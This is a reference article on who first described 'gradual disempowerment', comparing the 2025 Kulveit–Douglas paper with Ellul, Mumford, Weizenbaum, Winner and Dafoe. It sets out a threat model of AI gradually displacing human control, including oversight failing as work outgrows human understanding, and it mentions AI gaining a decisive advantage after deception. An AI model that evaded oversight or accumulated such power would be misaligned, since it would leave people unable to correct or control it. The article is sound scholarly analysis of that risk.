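# Who first described gradual disempowerment? The credit dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

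## The gradual disempowerment argument and how a claim to have said it first is tested

Gradual disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) presented the idea as an alternative to the scenarios that researchers on catastrophic AI risk had mostly studied. Scholars of technology had been writing about the loss of human control over machines and procedures since the 1950s, and researchers on automated decisions had described something similar in public offices. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety now disagree about whether the 2025 paper repeats these earlier arguments and whether it should have credited them.

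### The two communities

AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and with catastrophic risk. It began in small institutes and online forums in the 2000s, where writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a machine more intelligent than people would do with a badly specified goal. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a wider academic audience, and machine-learning researchers, many of them at the companies that build the largest models, later took it up. AI safety researchers publish on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as preprints and at machine-learning conferences. They typically ask whether a trained system might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and whether its developers could find out in time. According to Kulveit and colleagues, most work on existential risk from AI has focused on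 people misusing AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, and on autonomous systems acting abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception.

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, power and harm in AI systems already in use. It draws on computer ethics, law and science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. It took its present form in the 2010s, when courts, employers and lenders were increasingly using statistical scores to sort people. Its best-known meeting, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, began in 2018, and its researchers also publish much of their work in law reviews, social-science journals and books for general readers. They ask whom a system misjudges, who profits from it, and whether people it harms can appeal.

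The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are loose, and some researchers accept both. The 2025 paper has six authors: Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Their affiliations included Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto, the Montreal institute Mila and the British research funder ARIA, but they wrote for the AI safety community and wanted to change its habits.

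### The argument in six claims

"Alignment" in AI safety usually means the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions as well. They add that they are not calling today's institutions just, only somewhat responsive to human wants. Their argument then runs through six numbered claims, which in paraphrase are these:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and markets broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
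2. Two things keep them aligned: what people do on purpose, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose both kinds of hold on them, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
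5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If misalignment grows, especially in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers any irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential and not extinction alone.

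The argument depends mostly on the reliance described in the second claim. Institutions serve people because they need people's labour, thought and consent. The authors call this implicit alignment and argue that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. They serve customers who have money mainly because they also do useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines did not break this cycle, since a calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. If AI replaces human labour across nearly all cognitive work, money stops flowing mainly to workers,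 and producers lose their reason to attend to what workers want.

The decline may not be obvious. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

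The authors describe culture in evolutionary terms, with beliefs, practices and stories competing to spread. Until now all of these have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on cultural material themselves. The authors' early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the persona entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring it out even in a model from another company. This is thin evidence for a culture without human hosts, because human users and journalists did most of the spreading, and the authors call the harm small.

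The argument has better evidence when applied to the state. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who might one day refuse an order. Rentier states, which live more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxes, need their citizens less, so their rulers are freer to ignore the population. Political scientists made this comparison long before 2025. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to AI, arguing that a government that taxes AI companies, polices with AI surveillance and lets AI draft and interpret its laws would depend very little on its citizens. Elections might continue, but the winning politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what to legislate and what existing law means.

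The authors argue that competition would push people to hand control to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight of every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that hands decisions over, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning risks falling behind one that does not. Expectation alone can start the process, because firms and students who foresee automation stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more likely. This can happen without anyone planning it, since companies already resist regulation for the sake of future profit and states already race each other in AI research. It could also happen while each AI system faithfully follows its instructions, so the authors hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

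Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence one another for harm as readily as for good. The state can regulate the market and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry, which they cite as an example, spent decades working on both legislators and public attitudes. Fixing an economic problem can also weaken people politically. Suppose a government taxes AI-generated wealth and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue.

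The last step of the argument, that even the owners of AI-run companies lose control, is the hardest to accept. If companies run by obedient AI still pay dividends, their shareholders can still decide how to use the money, and the result looks like an extreme concentration of power among a few people. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that existing debate often concerns this kind of concentration, and asks readers to consider also that much of the power might pass to AI systems at everyone's expense. It argues that oversight could fail because the work is too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. This makes it conceivable that owners would lose control but doesn't show that it is likely, and the paper gives no worked example that traces how a shareholder or a president would lose power. It also says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

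The argument reached a peer-reviewed venue in July 2025, when the International Conference on Machine Learning published an eleven-page position paper by the same six authors (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* has a blunter title than the January paper, and its abstract replaces "human interests" with "human preferences". The reasoning in the abstract is otherwise the same, so January is the date that counts for deciding who came first.

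### Five components

Comparing this argument with an earlier book part by part is more informative than comparing the two as wholes, which tends to end in "it was all there already" or "it is nothing like it". The division into five components below is this reference's own; Kulveit and colleagues do not use it.

| Component | Its form in the 2025 argument | What an earlier text would need to contain |
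|---|---|---|
| Drift without a plotter | Ordinary incentives suffice; no person or AI system has to seek power | A loss of human control that nobody intended |
| Competitive pressure | Those who keep people in charge lose to those who automate | A reason why people who refuse the technology fall behind |
| Implicit alignment | Institutions serve people because they need people's labour, thought and consent | The claim that replacing people removes an institution's reason to serve them |
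| Mutual reinforcement | Losses in economy, culture and state worsen one another | A described link by which loss in one sphere causes loss in another |
| Permanence | The loss is effectively irreversible and amounts to an existential catastrophe | An argument that people could not regain their influence |

The six claims only partly match the parts of the argument. Claims 1 to 3 together make up implicit alignment, claim 5 is mutual reinforcement and claim 6 is permanence. Drift and competitive pressure have no separate claims, although both recur throughout the paper. Claim 4, that AI pursues bad incentives more efficiently, doesn't fit any part exactly but is closest to competitive pressure.

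Matches on some components are also stronger evidence than matches on others. Critics of capitalism, bureaucracy and the arms race have all described outcomes that nobody chose and that competition enforced, so an earlier text can match the 2025 paper on drift and competitive pressure without being about the same thing. A match on implicit alignment would be far stronger evidence, because that component includes a specific cause and a specific condition under which it stops working.

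### How sociologists of science judge priority

Priority is the credit for having stated an idea first, and by convention it goes to whoever published first. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made disputes over priority a subject of research in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, his 1957 presidential address to the American Sociological Society. He asked why scientists had fought so bitterly over who came first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. He attributed the fights to the rules of science as an institution more than to vanity, because modest people fought too, as did friends and compatriots who had nothing to gain. Scientists expect originality of one another, but anyone who publishes a finding gives it away for others to use, and recognition is the only property the discoverer keeps. People who see a finding used without that recognition therefore react much as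 they would to a theft, whether or not anyone acted in bad faith.

Four years later Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, discussed discoveries that several people make independently, which he called multiples. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Merton argued that multiples were the rule and that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, needed explaining rather than multiples. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke in the *London Review of Books*, is that scientists worry about priority because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, so a singleton is a multiple that the first publication cut short. The thesis is hard to refute, because one can say of any singleton that others would have made the discovery later. *Classics in Historiography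 of Science*, a series of essays on a University of Turku blog, notes Merton's own remark that many people had made the argument from multiples before him.

If independent discovery is common, similarity between two texts is weak evidence that the later author borrowed from the earlier one.

In 1968, in the essay *On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory*, Merton proposed names for different degrees of resemblance between an earlier idea and a later one. According to *Major Works by Robert K. Merton*, the essay was one of two he added to the enlarged edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A rediscovery is a later idea equivalent to an earlier one, with the same implications. In an anticipation, the earlier idea overlaps with the later one, but its author did not draw the same consequences from it. In an adumbration, the earlier author only vaguely foreshadowed the later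 idea and followed up almost none of it.

Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines", which a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1863, is a convenient test case. Butler wrote that people were growing more subservient to machines day by day and that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world. His letter describes a gradual drift and something like permanence, but it does not argue that governments or markets would stop serving people once they no longer needed human work. The letter only foreshadows the 2025 argument, because a reader would have to supply that mechanism from the later paper.

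Merton also had a name for that habit, adumbrationism, which means searching old books for every new idea and mistaking a faint likeness for identity. Historians of science call the same failing "precursoritis". Their standard case is Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and devout Catholic who looked for the medieval forerunners of modern science and found that many of them were French, members of the University of Paris, or men of the Church. People who look for precursors seem to find them often in their own traditions. This applies to every side of the present dispute, since an STS scholar will recognise the 2025 argument in STS and a long-standing reader of LessWrong will recognise it in old forum posts.

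Merton's scheme needs some care here. Two astronomers who calculate the position of the same planet have plainly found the same thing, but gradual disempowerment is a conditional argument about the future that no observation has yet confirmed, and whether two versions of it are "equivalent" is partly a matter of interpretation. The vocabulary has also changed. An author in the 1950s who wrote about "technique" or "the machine" could not have discussed language models and should not lose credit for that. A reasonable test is whether the earlier text describes the same cause leading to the same effect.

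### Four questions inside a credit dispute

Disputes over credit usually involve four questions: who said it first, whether the later authors knew, whether they should have cited it, and whether anything was lost because they did not. The answers can differ widely. In the 1770s Henry Cavendish worked out laws of electricity that are now named after Coulomb and Ohm, but they stayed in his notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell edited them in 1879. Cavendish was first, but Coulomb and Ohm could not have known about his work and so did not owe him a citation. Something was still lost, because physicists had to do the work again.

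Who described gradual disempowerment first depends on which part of the argument is meant. It has five components, and a different person may have been first to describe each one. Perhaps no one combined all five before 2025. An author who described drift and competitive pressure decades ago has priority only for those two components.

Evidence of whether each later author knew of the earlier work lies in reference lists, acknowledgements, earlier writings and later statements. A missing reference does not prove that an author was unaware of the work, and a reference does not prove that the author read it. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, hoped to make such ignorance rarer. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Garfield (2004) recalls that a 1961 magazine article by Merton on multiples encouraged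 him to use the index to demonstrate unwitting repetition in science. But following citations cannot lead a researcher from one literature to another if the two never cite each other. Keyword searches help little when one group writes "existential risk" and the other "autonomous technology".

Academic authors are ordinarily expected to cite the work they used and the closest earlier work, so that readers can judge what is new. This duty is stronger when they claim more novelty. Kulveit and colleagues claim less novelty than some readers may assume. They contrast their scenario with the takeovers "commonly discussed in AI safety", and when they call something unprecedented, they mean what AI can do, not their own idea. They also say that work on the problem must draw on economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies and several other fields. Their list, offered only as a set of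 examples, does not include STS or AI ethics.

One possible defence of a missing citation is that the idea was already too well known to need one. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", which Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, explains as an idea succeeding so completely that people keep using it but no longer name its source. Merton thought this was more common in the natural sciences, where knowledge is highly codified, than in the social sciences. The defence might cover the general idea that people can lose control of their machines, which is familiar from science fiction. It does not cover the rest of the argument, because *Gradual Disempowerment* presented it to AI safety researchers as something their field had neglected, and an idea neglected in a field is not familiar enough there to go without a citation.

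In a 1963 paper, Merton argued that multiple discovery makes scientists more likely to take up a finding promptly and helps to confirm that the finding is true. By that reasoning, it would count slightly in favour of the 2025 argument if sociologists and machine-learning researchers had reached it separately. But a missing citation can deprive the earlier authors of recognition, and with it jobs and funding. The later authors can lose out too, because an old idea usually comes with objections, failed remedies and case studies that they may miss. This second loss can be checked, because anyone who alleges it should be able to point to a mistake in the 2025 paper that the older literature would have prevented, or to a remedy in that literature that the paper lacks.

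## Books on technology beyond human control, 1954 to 1986

Four authors have the strongest claims to have described parts of the 2025 argument first: the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American historian Lewis Mumford, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the political theorist Langdon Winner. Kulveit and colleagues cite none of them. All four wrote about autonomous technology, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and escapes human direction, though only Ellul came close to fully accepting it. They disagreed about why people lose control of technology and whether they could regain it, so their claims have to be judged separately.

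### Technique and the megamachine

Ellul, who taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux, wrote *The Technological Society* between 1952 and 1954, according to Crabtree (2022). It was published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. By "technique" Ellul meant any method people have rationally devised for efficiency, so the term covers police work and advertising as well as machines.

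In his second chapter, Ellul argues that technique grows without anyone deciding that it should, as engineers, clerks and managers make small improvements that make others possible. He called this self-augmentation and held that it is irreversible within a given civilisation. He also regarded the choice between methods as automatic, because once people have measured which of two methods is more efficient, they have nothing left to decide. Ellul remarks that a machine could make the same choice, in a passage that Winner (1977) reproduces on page 236 of *Autonomous Technology*.

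Ellul also explained why refusing to adopt efficient methods fails. People who keep to traditional methods lose to rivals who use efficient ones, and those who switch can win only by submitting to the efficient methods. Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about a company that insists on human oversight while its competitors do without it. The 2025 paper's account of drift and competitive pressure is therefore a rediscovery in Merton's sense, though a match on these two components is weak evidence.

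Ellul's chapter on the state is closer to the distinctive part of the 2025 argument. He wrote that techniques can change what government rests on even if the constitution stays the same. Experts present one solution as the only reasonable one, and a politician who prefers another does so at his own risk. In extracts that Winner prints on pages 256 and 257, the state rests on the knowledge of a technical elite and no longer on the average citizen. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine elected politicians asking AI systems what to legislate. But Ellul's citizens lose influence because they cannot follow the technical work, whereas in the 2025 paper they lose it because the state can function without them, so Ellul only partly foreshadows the idea of implicit alignment.

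Ellul does describe links between the economy and the state. He argues that large industrial techniques require planning, that only the state can plan on that scale, and that planning takes decisions away from voters. This anticipates mutual reinforcement. Whether he anticipated permanence is less clear. *The Technological Society* describes the growth of technique as irreversible, but *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, calls it unjust and superficial to read Ellul as a doomsayer, because his other writings carry a message of freedom and hope. This too seems best graded as an anticipation, since he treated the process as irreversible without concluding that humanity had lost its future.

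In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, Mumford argued that the first complex machine was made up of people, the labourers who built the Egyptian pyramids under a king and his officials. He called this organisation the megamachine and thought that modern states and corporations had rebuilt it with more advanced technology.

Mumford came closest to the 2025 argument in a short essay of 1964, "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics". Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, quotes its thesis that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late neolithic times, one centred on large systems, "immensely powerful, but inherently unstable", and the other centred on people, weaker but more durable. Mumford attributed the instability to the ancient system's dependence on human components, who had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed. He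 argued that automation had at last freed the system from that dependence. He added that the managers were trapped inside the organisation they had perfected, and that ordinary people accepted it in exchange for material abundance.

Kulveit and colleagues note that a dictator's guard might one day refuse an order. Mumford had identified the same check on power, and the same way of removing it, sixty years earlier. His comfortable, bribed population also resembles what they call relative disempowerment. Mumford therefore closely anticipated their point about implicit alignment, but they did not simply rediscover his, because he gave it only a few sentences and applied it only to obedience. He did not argue that producers serve people because people earn and spend money.

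Mumford's account differs more from the 2025 paper on other components. Winner reports on pages 108 and 109 that Mumford blamed greed, pride and the hunger for power, whereas the 2025 account doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Competition between rivals doesn't drive the process Mumford describes either. The "pentagon of power" in his 1970 volume joins energy, productivity, profit, political control and publicity, and loosely anticipates the three societal systems in the 2025 paper. Mumford didn't think the loss of control was necessarily permanent, but in a passage that Winner quotes, he said escape would take something like a spontaneous religious conversion.

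### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and it troubled him that people confided in it. He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976.

The ninth chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", concerns large systems that many programmers have patched over many years. Once the original programmers have left, nobody knows all the rules the system applies. Weizenbaum argued that people who rely on the system's output cannot say what criteria it is based on, and that they dare not change the program much because a change might disable it beyond repair. Such systems can therefore only grow, and an institution keeps them because it can no longer work without them.

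After the Second World War, governments, banks and armies had more paperwork than their clerks could handle, and many people concluded that the computer had arrived just in time. In the first chapter, Weizenbaum argued that it had arrived in time to spare institutions from having to change. An overwhelmed welfare administration, for example, might have had to simplify its rules or hand decisions to local offices, but the computer allowed it to carry on as before. Once the computer was part of every procedure, removing it would have wrecked the institution. Weizenbaum concluded that the computer had become indispensable only through use.

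Weizenbaum anticipated permanence here, and gave a more concrete mechanism than the 2025 paper does for why an office could not simply go back to human staff. He also anticipated drift, since no administrator set out to make the organisation irreversible. He came less close to implicit alignment. He saw that dependence on human clerks had put pressure on institutions to reform and that machines relieved the pressure, but he did not say that the institutions would stop serving the public. Kulveit and colleagues describe organisations that competition forces to automate, whereas Weizenbaum insisted that organisations had a choice and wanted them to admit it.

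### Winner on drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

Winner thanks Weizenbaum, his colleague at MIT, for comments on *Autonomous Technology*. The book began at Berkeley, where in December 1964 Winner heard a student speaker urge the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. He took the many existing claims that technology was out of control and asked whether the idea could take a reasonable form (p. 306). He quotes Ellul at length throughout, so Ellul deserves some of the credit that might seem to be Winner's. But Winner defined the claims more carefully and gave cases for them that a reader can check.

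Winner used the term "technological drift" (pages 88 to 100) for what happens when many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. American political scientists of the time held that people whose interests are at stake will organise and bargain. Winner objected that people often discover their interest too late, and he compared this kind of politics to closing the barn door after the horses have left. Campaigns against air pollution, or against the loss of privacy to information technology, began after the harm had taken hold.

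Some of these effects were unforeseeable. People could have foreseen and limited others, such as the rising noise in cities, but did not. Winner's explanation was that modern societies expect a technology to do more than its makers intended, hope the extra effects will be good, and dislike having to ask in advance whether they will be. His example was television, which children had been watching for almost thirty years before its effects on them became a legitimate question for social science. He called the pattern "a voluntary determinism", which lasts only as long as people do not demand to know the outcome early.

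Winner's account meets the test for drift that nobody planned, and the 2025 version is a rediscovery of it, but the two give different causes. Winner's people drift because they don't ask where they are going, whereas the managers in the 2025 paper may know and still automate because their rivals will. Winner's diagnosis leaves more room for public deliberation as a remedy, although he doubted that research and forecasting alone would be enough.

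On pages 100 to 106, Winner describes the technological imperative, the requirement that a society rearrange itself so that a technology can work. A car is useless without roads, fuel, repair shops and factories. Once people rely on electricity for basic activities, they must build enough power plants to meet demand, and anyone who objects seems irresponsible or mad. Winner borrows a longer chain from the historian David Landes. Textile machines needed coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, iron needed more coal, and moving all of it led to railways, which needed still more iron. Each step was reasonable given the one before it, yet Winner concludes that societies have made enormous investments that they did not choose and might have tried to avoid.

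On pages 103 and 104, Winner notes that people frequently adapt before the technology arrives. Governments of poorer countries studied the industrial ones and rebuilt their schools, customs and institutions in preparation. Kulveit and colleagues make an unexpectedly similar claim in their 2025 paper about firms and students who stop investing in human skills because they expect automation. In both accounts, expecting the change helps to bring it about. The imperative is still weak evidence for competitive pressure, because the penalty for refusing is a technology that fails to work rather than defeat by a rival. It is more relevant to permanence, because it explains why a society that depends on a system cannot easily stop supplying what the system needs.

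Reverse adaptation is Winner's own term and his most original contribution. He defines it on page 229 as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People revise their goal to fit the tool they have, instead of choosing a goal first and then looking for a tool, as they ordinarily would. His example for individuals, on page 235, is standardised testing in American schools, which changed what schools treated as education. The College Board's machine-scored tests could measure only what a student can show by marking squares on a sheet. Students and teachers learned to aim at the test, and writing skills appeared to be declining. An official of the testing organisation said that teachers would not require writing if the test did not.

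Winner then applies the idea to large organisations and the machinery that they run. On pages 242 to 250 he lists five things that they do to avoid being steered from outside:

1. They control their markets, by buying up suppliers or signing long contracts with the state.
2. They influence the politicians and regulators who are supposed to supervise them.
3. They look for a new mission when the old one ends. After the Moon landings the American space agency NASA proposed shuttles, trips to Mars and space colonies, and Winner thought the real aim was to keep its teams and equipment together.
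4. They create the wants that they satisfy, through advertising and product design.
5. They announce a threat or a shortage that only their own growth can meet.

Power companies combined the last two by spending millions to advertise appliances that consume electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. Winner reminds readers on page 242 that by a "system" he means an arrangement of people and machines in which human beings are fully present, so these are patterns in what staff and managers do, not in what equipment wants.

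Winner comes closest to the idea of implicit alignment in the reasoning behind the list (pages 241 and 246). He argues that an organisation that depends on people with independent wants has to respond to them, and that this dependence is a risk to the organisation. If large systems really did depend on a society with autonomous needs, he says, modern technology would look considerably different and there would probably be fewer such systems. They avoid this dependence by shaping the needs. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he held that dependence on people keeps institutions responsive and that institutions can outgrow it.

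In his account, however, the organisation still needs its customers and has to keep them "permanently mobilized" for consumption. In the 2025 account, AI replaces people as workers and advisers, and eventually producers need not care what people want at all. He anticipated implicit alignment, the idea that people are protected while institutions need them, but not the replacement by AI that ends this protection.

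The same list includes ways that power in one area can reinforce power in another. Economic size gives a company influence over its regulator, weak regulation lets it grow, and it can spend the proceeds on changing what the public wants. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to make this point. But Winner rejected Ellul's further claim that large technical organisations would merge under one all-controlling state. He argues on pages 252 to 255 that each would be strong enough to resist the others. In the world he describes, several powerful systems pull in different directions, which gives people more openings than a single system would.

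### A harvester and an emperor

Winner developed the economic side in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in 1980 in *Modern Technology*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, and reprinted in his 1986 book. His best-documented case of harm that nobody plotted is the mechanical tomato harvester. University of California researchers had been developing it since the late 1940s, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, and only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost.

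Nobody claimed that the researchers wanted this. Winner cites William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy and concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Science, invention and profit reinforced one another in patterns that already favoured large agricultural businesses. Small growers could not keep up, although Winner does not develop this into a general account of competition. The comparison with gradual disempowerment is limited because the large growers gained what the small growers and pickers lost, so power moved between groups of people rather than away from humans.

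The hardest question for the 2025 paper is whether the people at the top can lose control too, and it offers no worked example. *Autonomous Technology* gives one on pages 299 and 300, taken from the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise for a war on two fronts. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance to the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done, and the Kaiser could not see how to stop the plan he had started. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars on fixed timetables, and the arrangements had taken a year of work.

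Tuchman also found evidence that the army could have halted the plan. The Kaiser failed to stop it partly because he relied on a subordinate's account of what was possible. If anything, that makes the example more relevant to AI advisers, since Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight to fail when work becomes too complex for overseers to follow. But the Kaiser lost control of one decision for a short time, and the case gives no reason to think such losses add up to a permanent one.

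### Autonomous, or no longer steered?

Winner did not literally believe that technology runs itself, although his title suggests it. On page 105 he says that each kind of runaway change combines a real process in the world with a disposition among people to let it continue. On pages 227 and 228 he compares technology to a car. He says someone is driving it, but the relation between driver and car has become problematic.

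He returns to this in his last chapter, using Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, unlike the films, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs away. The creature is harmless at first and turns violent only after Victor refuses it a place in the world. For Winner, modern technology is likewise an unfinished creation that people have neglected. He calls technology a "license to forget" (p. 315) because people welcome a device partly because it lets them stop thinking about the task.

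Winner's answer is therefore mostly that people have stopped steering technology, and that steering gets harder the longer they leave it. In a few places he goes further. On page 305 he disagrees with the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who wrote that technical means merely appear to be autonomous, and says that at times the difference between appearance and reality disappears. But he only hints that the loss of control could be permanent. He probably did not believe it was, because he closed the book with a proposal he called epistemological Luddism, which meant taking selected technologies out of use for a while to find out what people depend on and what they could change.

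Winner kept looking for ways to steer technology. According to Bennett's *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (2021), he attacked the technology assessment movement in 1972 as inadequate for the deepest problems, later mourned the closure of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and in his Bernal Prize lecture proposed reviving it with panels of ordinary citizens.

The table puts the four authors side by side. "Absent" means that the author left the component out or argued against it.

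| Component | Ellul | Mumford | Weizenbaum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift without a plotter | Rediscovery (ch. 2) | Absent; he blames the desire for power | Anticipation (ch. 1) | Rediscovery (pp. 88–100) |
| Competitive pressure | Rediscovery (ch. 2) | Absent as a cause | Absent; he stresses choice | Adumbration (tomato growers) |
| Implicit alignment | Adumbration (ch. 4) | Anticipation (1964 essay) | Adumbration (ch. 1) | Anticipation (pp. 241, 246) |
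| Mutual reinforcement | Anticipation (chs. 3–4) | Adumbration (1970 volume) | Absent | Anticipation (pp. 242–250) |
| Permanence | Anticipation (ch. 2) | Absent; escape is possible | Anticipation (ch. 9) | Adumbration (pp. 89, 104) |

Ellul has the best overall claim to have described gradual disempowerment first, and Mumford has the best claim to have described its most important component. None of the four explained the economic half of implicit alignment, in which people earn income by working and that income gives producers a reason to provide what people want.

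### The objection from inside STS

Many scholars in science and technology studies (STS) would not want credit for describing gradual disempowerment first. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts", which became the founding statement of the approach known as the social construction of technology. They argued that a technology does not develop according to an inner logic, because different groups disagree about what it is and what problem it should solve.

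Their main case is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model of the 1870s because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders saw the danger as a defect. Promoters first offered air-filled tyres as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at the tyres until cyclists using them began to win races, then accepted them as a way to go faster. The modern bicycle was one possible outcome of these disputes, and it seems inevitable only in hindsight.

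The bicycle case is a problem for Ellul, because people can automatically choose the most efficient method only if they already agree on what it is for, and the cyclists did not agree. It is a weaker objection to Winner, who had already discussed a similar position in 1980 under the name "social determination of technology". He accepted that it corrects the naive determinism in which technology develops on its own and then shapes society. But he objected that, taken literally, it makes technical things irrelevant, and researchers think they have explained everything once they have identified the powerful people behind a machine. He offered his own approach as a complement.

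Some of Winner's examples are about groups deliberately shaping technology. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped him break the moulders' union. Winner's more famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He says the planner Robert Moses built them to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who used them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed that account in 1999, partly because the rules already barred buses from the parkways.

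Winner answered the constructivists in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He wrote that they studied how technologies arise but neglected what the results do to people afterwards. He also argued that they paid little attention to the slower economic and cultural processes underneath design disputes, and that they avoided saying whether any outcome was good or bad. Finally, he said they counted the groups that took part in a dispute but overlooked those with no voice in it. A study of the groups that negotiated the design of California's tomato harvester, for example, could easily leave out the pickers whom the machine put out of work.

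Both sides have a point, and they partly address different questions. Pinch and Bijker showed that a design could have turned out otherwise. Winner asked whether anyone directs the combined effect of thousands of designs, which a history of the bicycle alone cannot answer. The dispute did not push Winner out of the field. According to Bennett, the Society for Social Studies of Science awarded him its Bernal Prize in 2020, jointly with Sharon Traweek. Dotson (2015) credits him with the first analysis of the political implications of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than society shapes technology.

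The dispute makes it harder to credit STS as a whole with the idea first, because the books that most resemble the 2025 argument defend a position that much of STS spent the following decades criticising as determinist. Critics made the same charge against gradual AI scenarios in 2026.

### Competition as the missing mechanism

Neither Ellul nor Winner satisfactorily explained why societies would end up on the same technological path when individual designs are so open to dispute. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later became known for his work on AI governance, proposed an explanation in his 2015 article "On Technological Determinism". It appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the STS journal that had printed Winner's reply to the constructivists. Dafoe begins by observing that critics mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, but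 he thought the view was worth rebuilding in a limited form.

He called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It works like natural selection, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Societies and organisations try different combinations of technology and social arrangements, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some combinations bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Groups with the stronger combinations conquer their rivals, outsell them or frighten them into imitation.
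4. Over time the stronger combinations spread and the others become rare, whether or not the people living under them would have chosen them.

Japan in the second half of the nineteenth century illustrates the third step. Its rulers had kept most foreign trade and influence out for over two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports, a new government built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy within a few decades. Japanese reformers argued over many details, but a government that had rejected industrial weapons altogether would have risked foreign domination.

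In Dafoe's theory, the mechanism holds best at a large scale, over long periods and under strong competition. At a smaller scale, or where rivals do not threaten one another, several designs may do equally well, and the preferences of particular groups then decide between them. Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle is therefore compatible with a determinist account of industrial armies. Dafoe treated his mechanism as a special case of a more general theory of selection that also allows for mild versions of constructivism.

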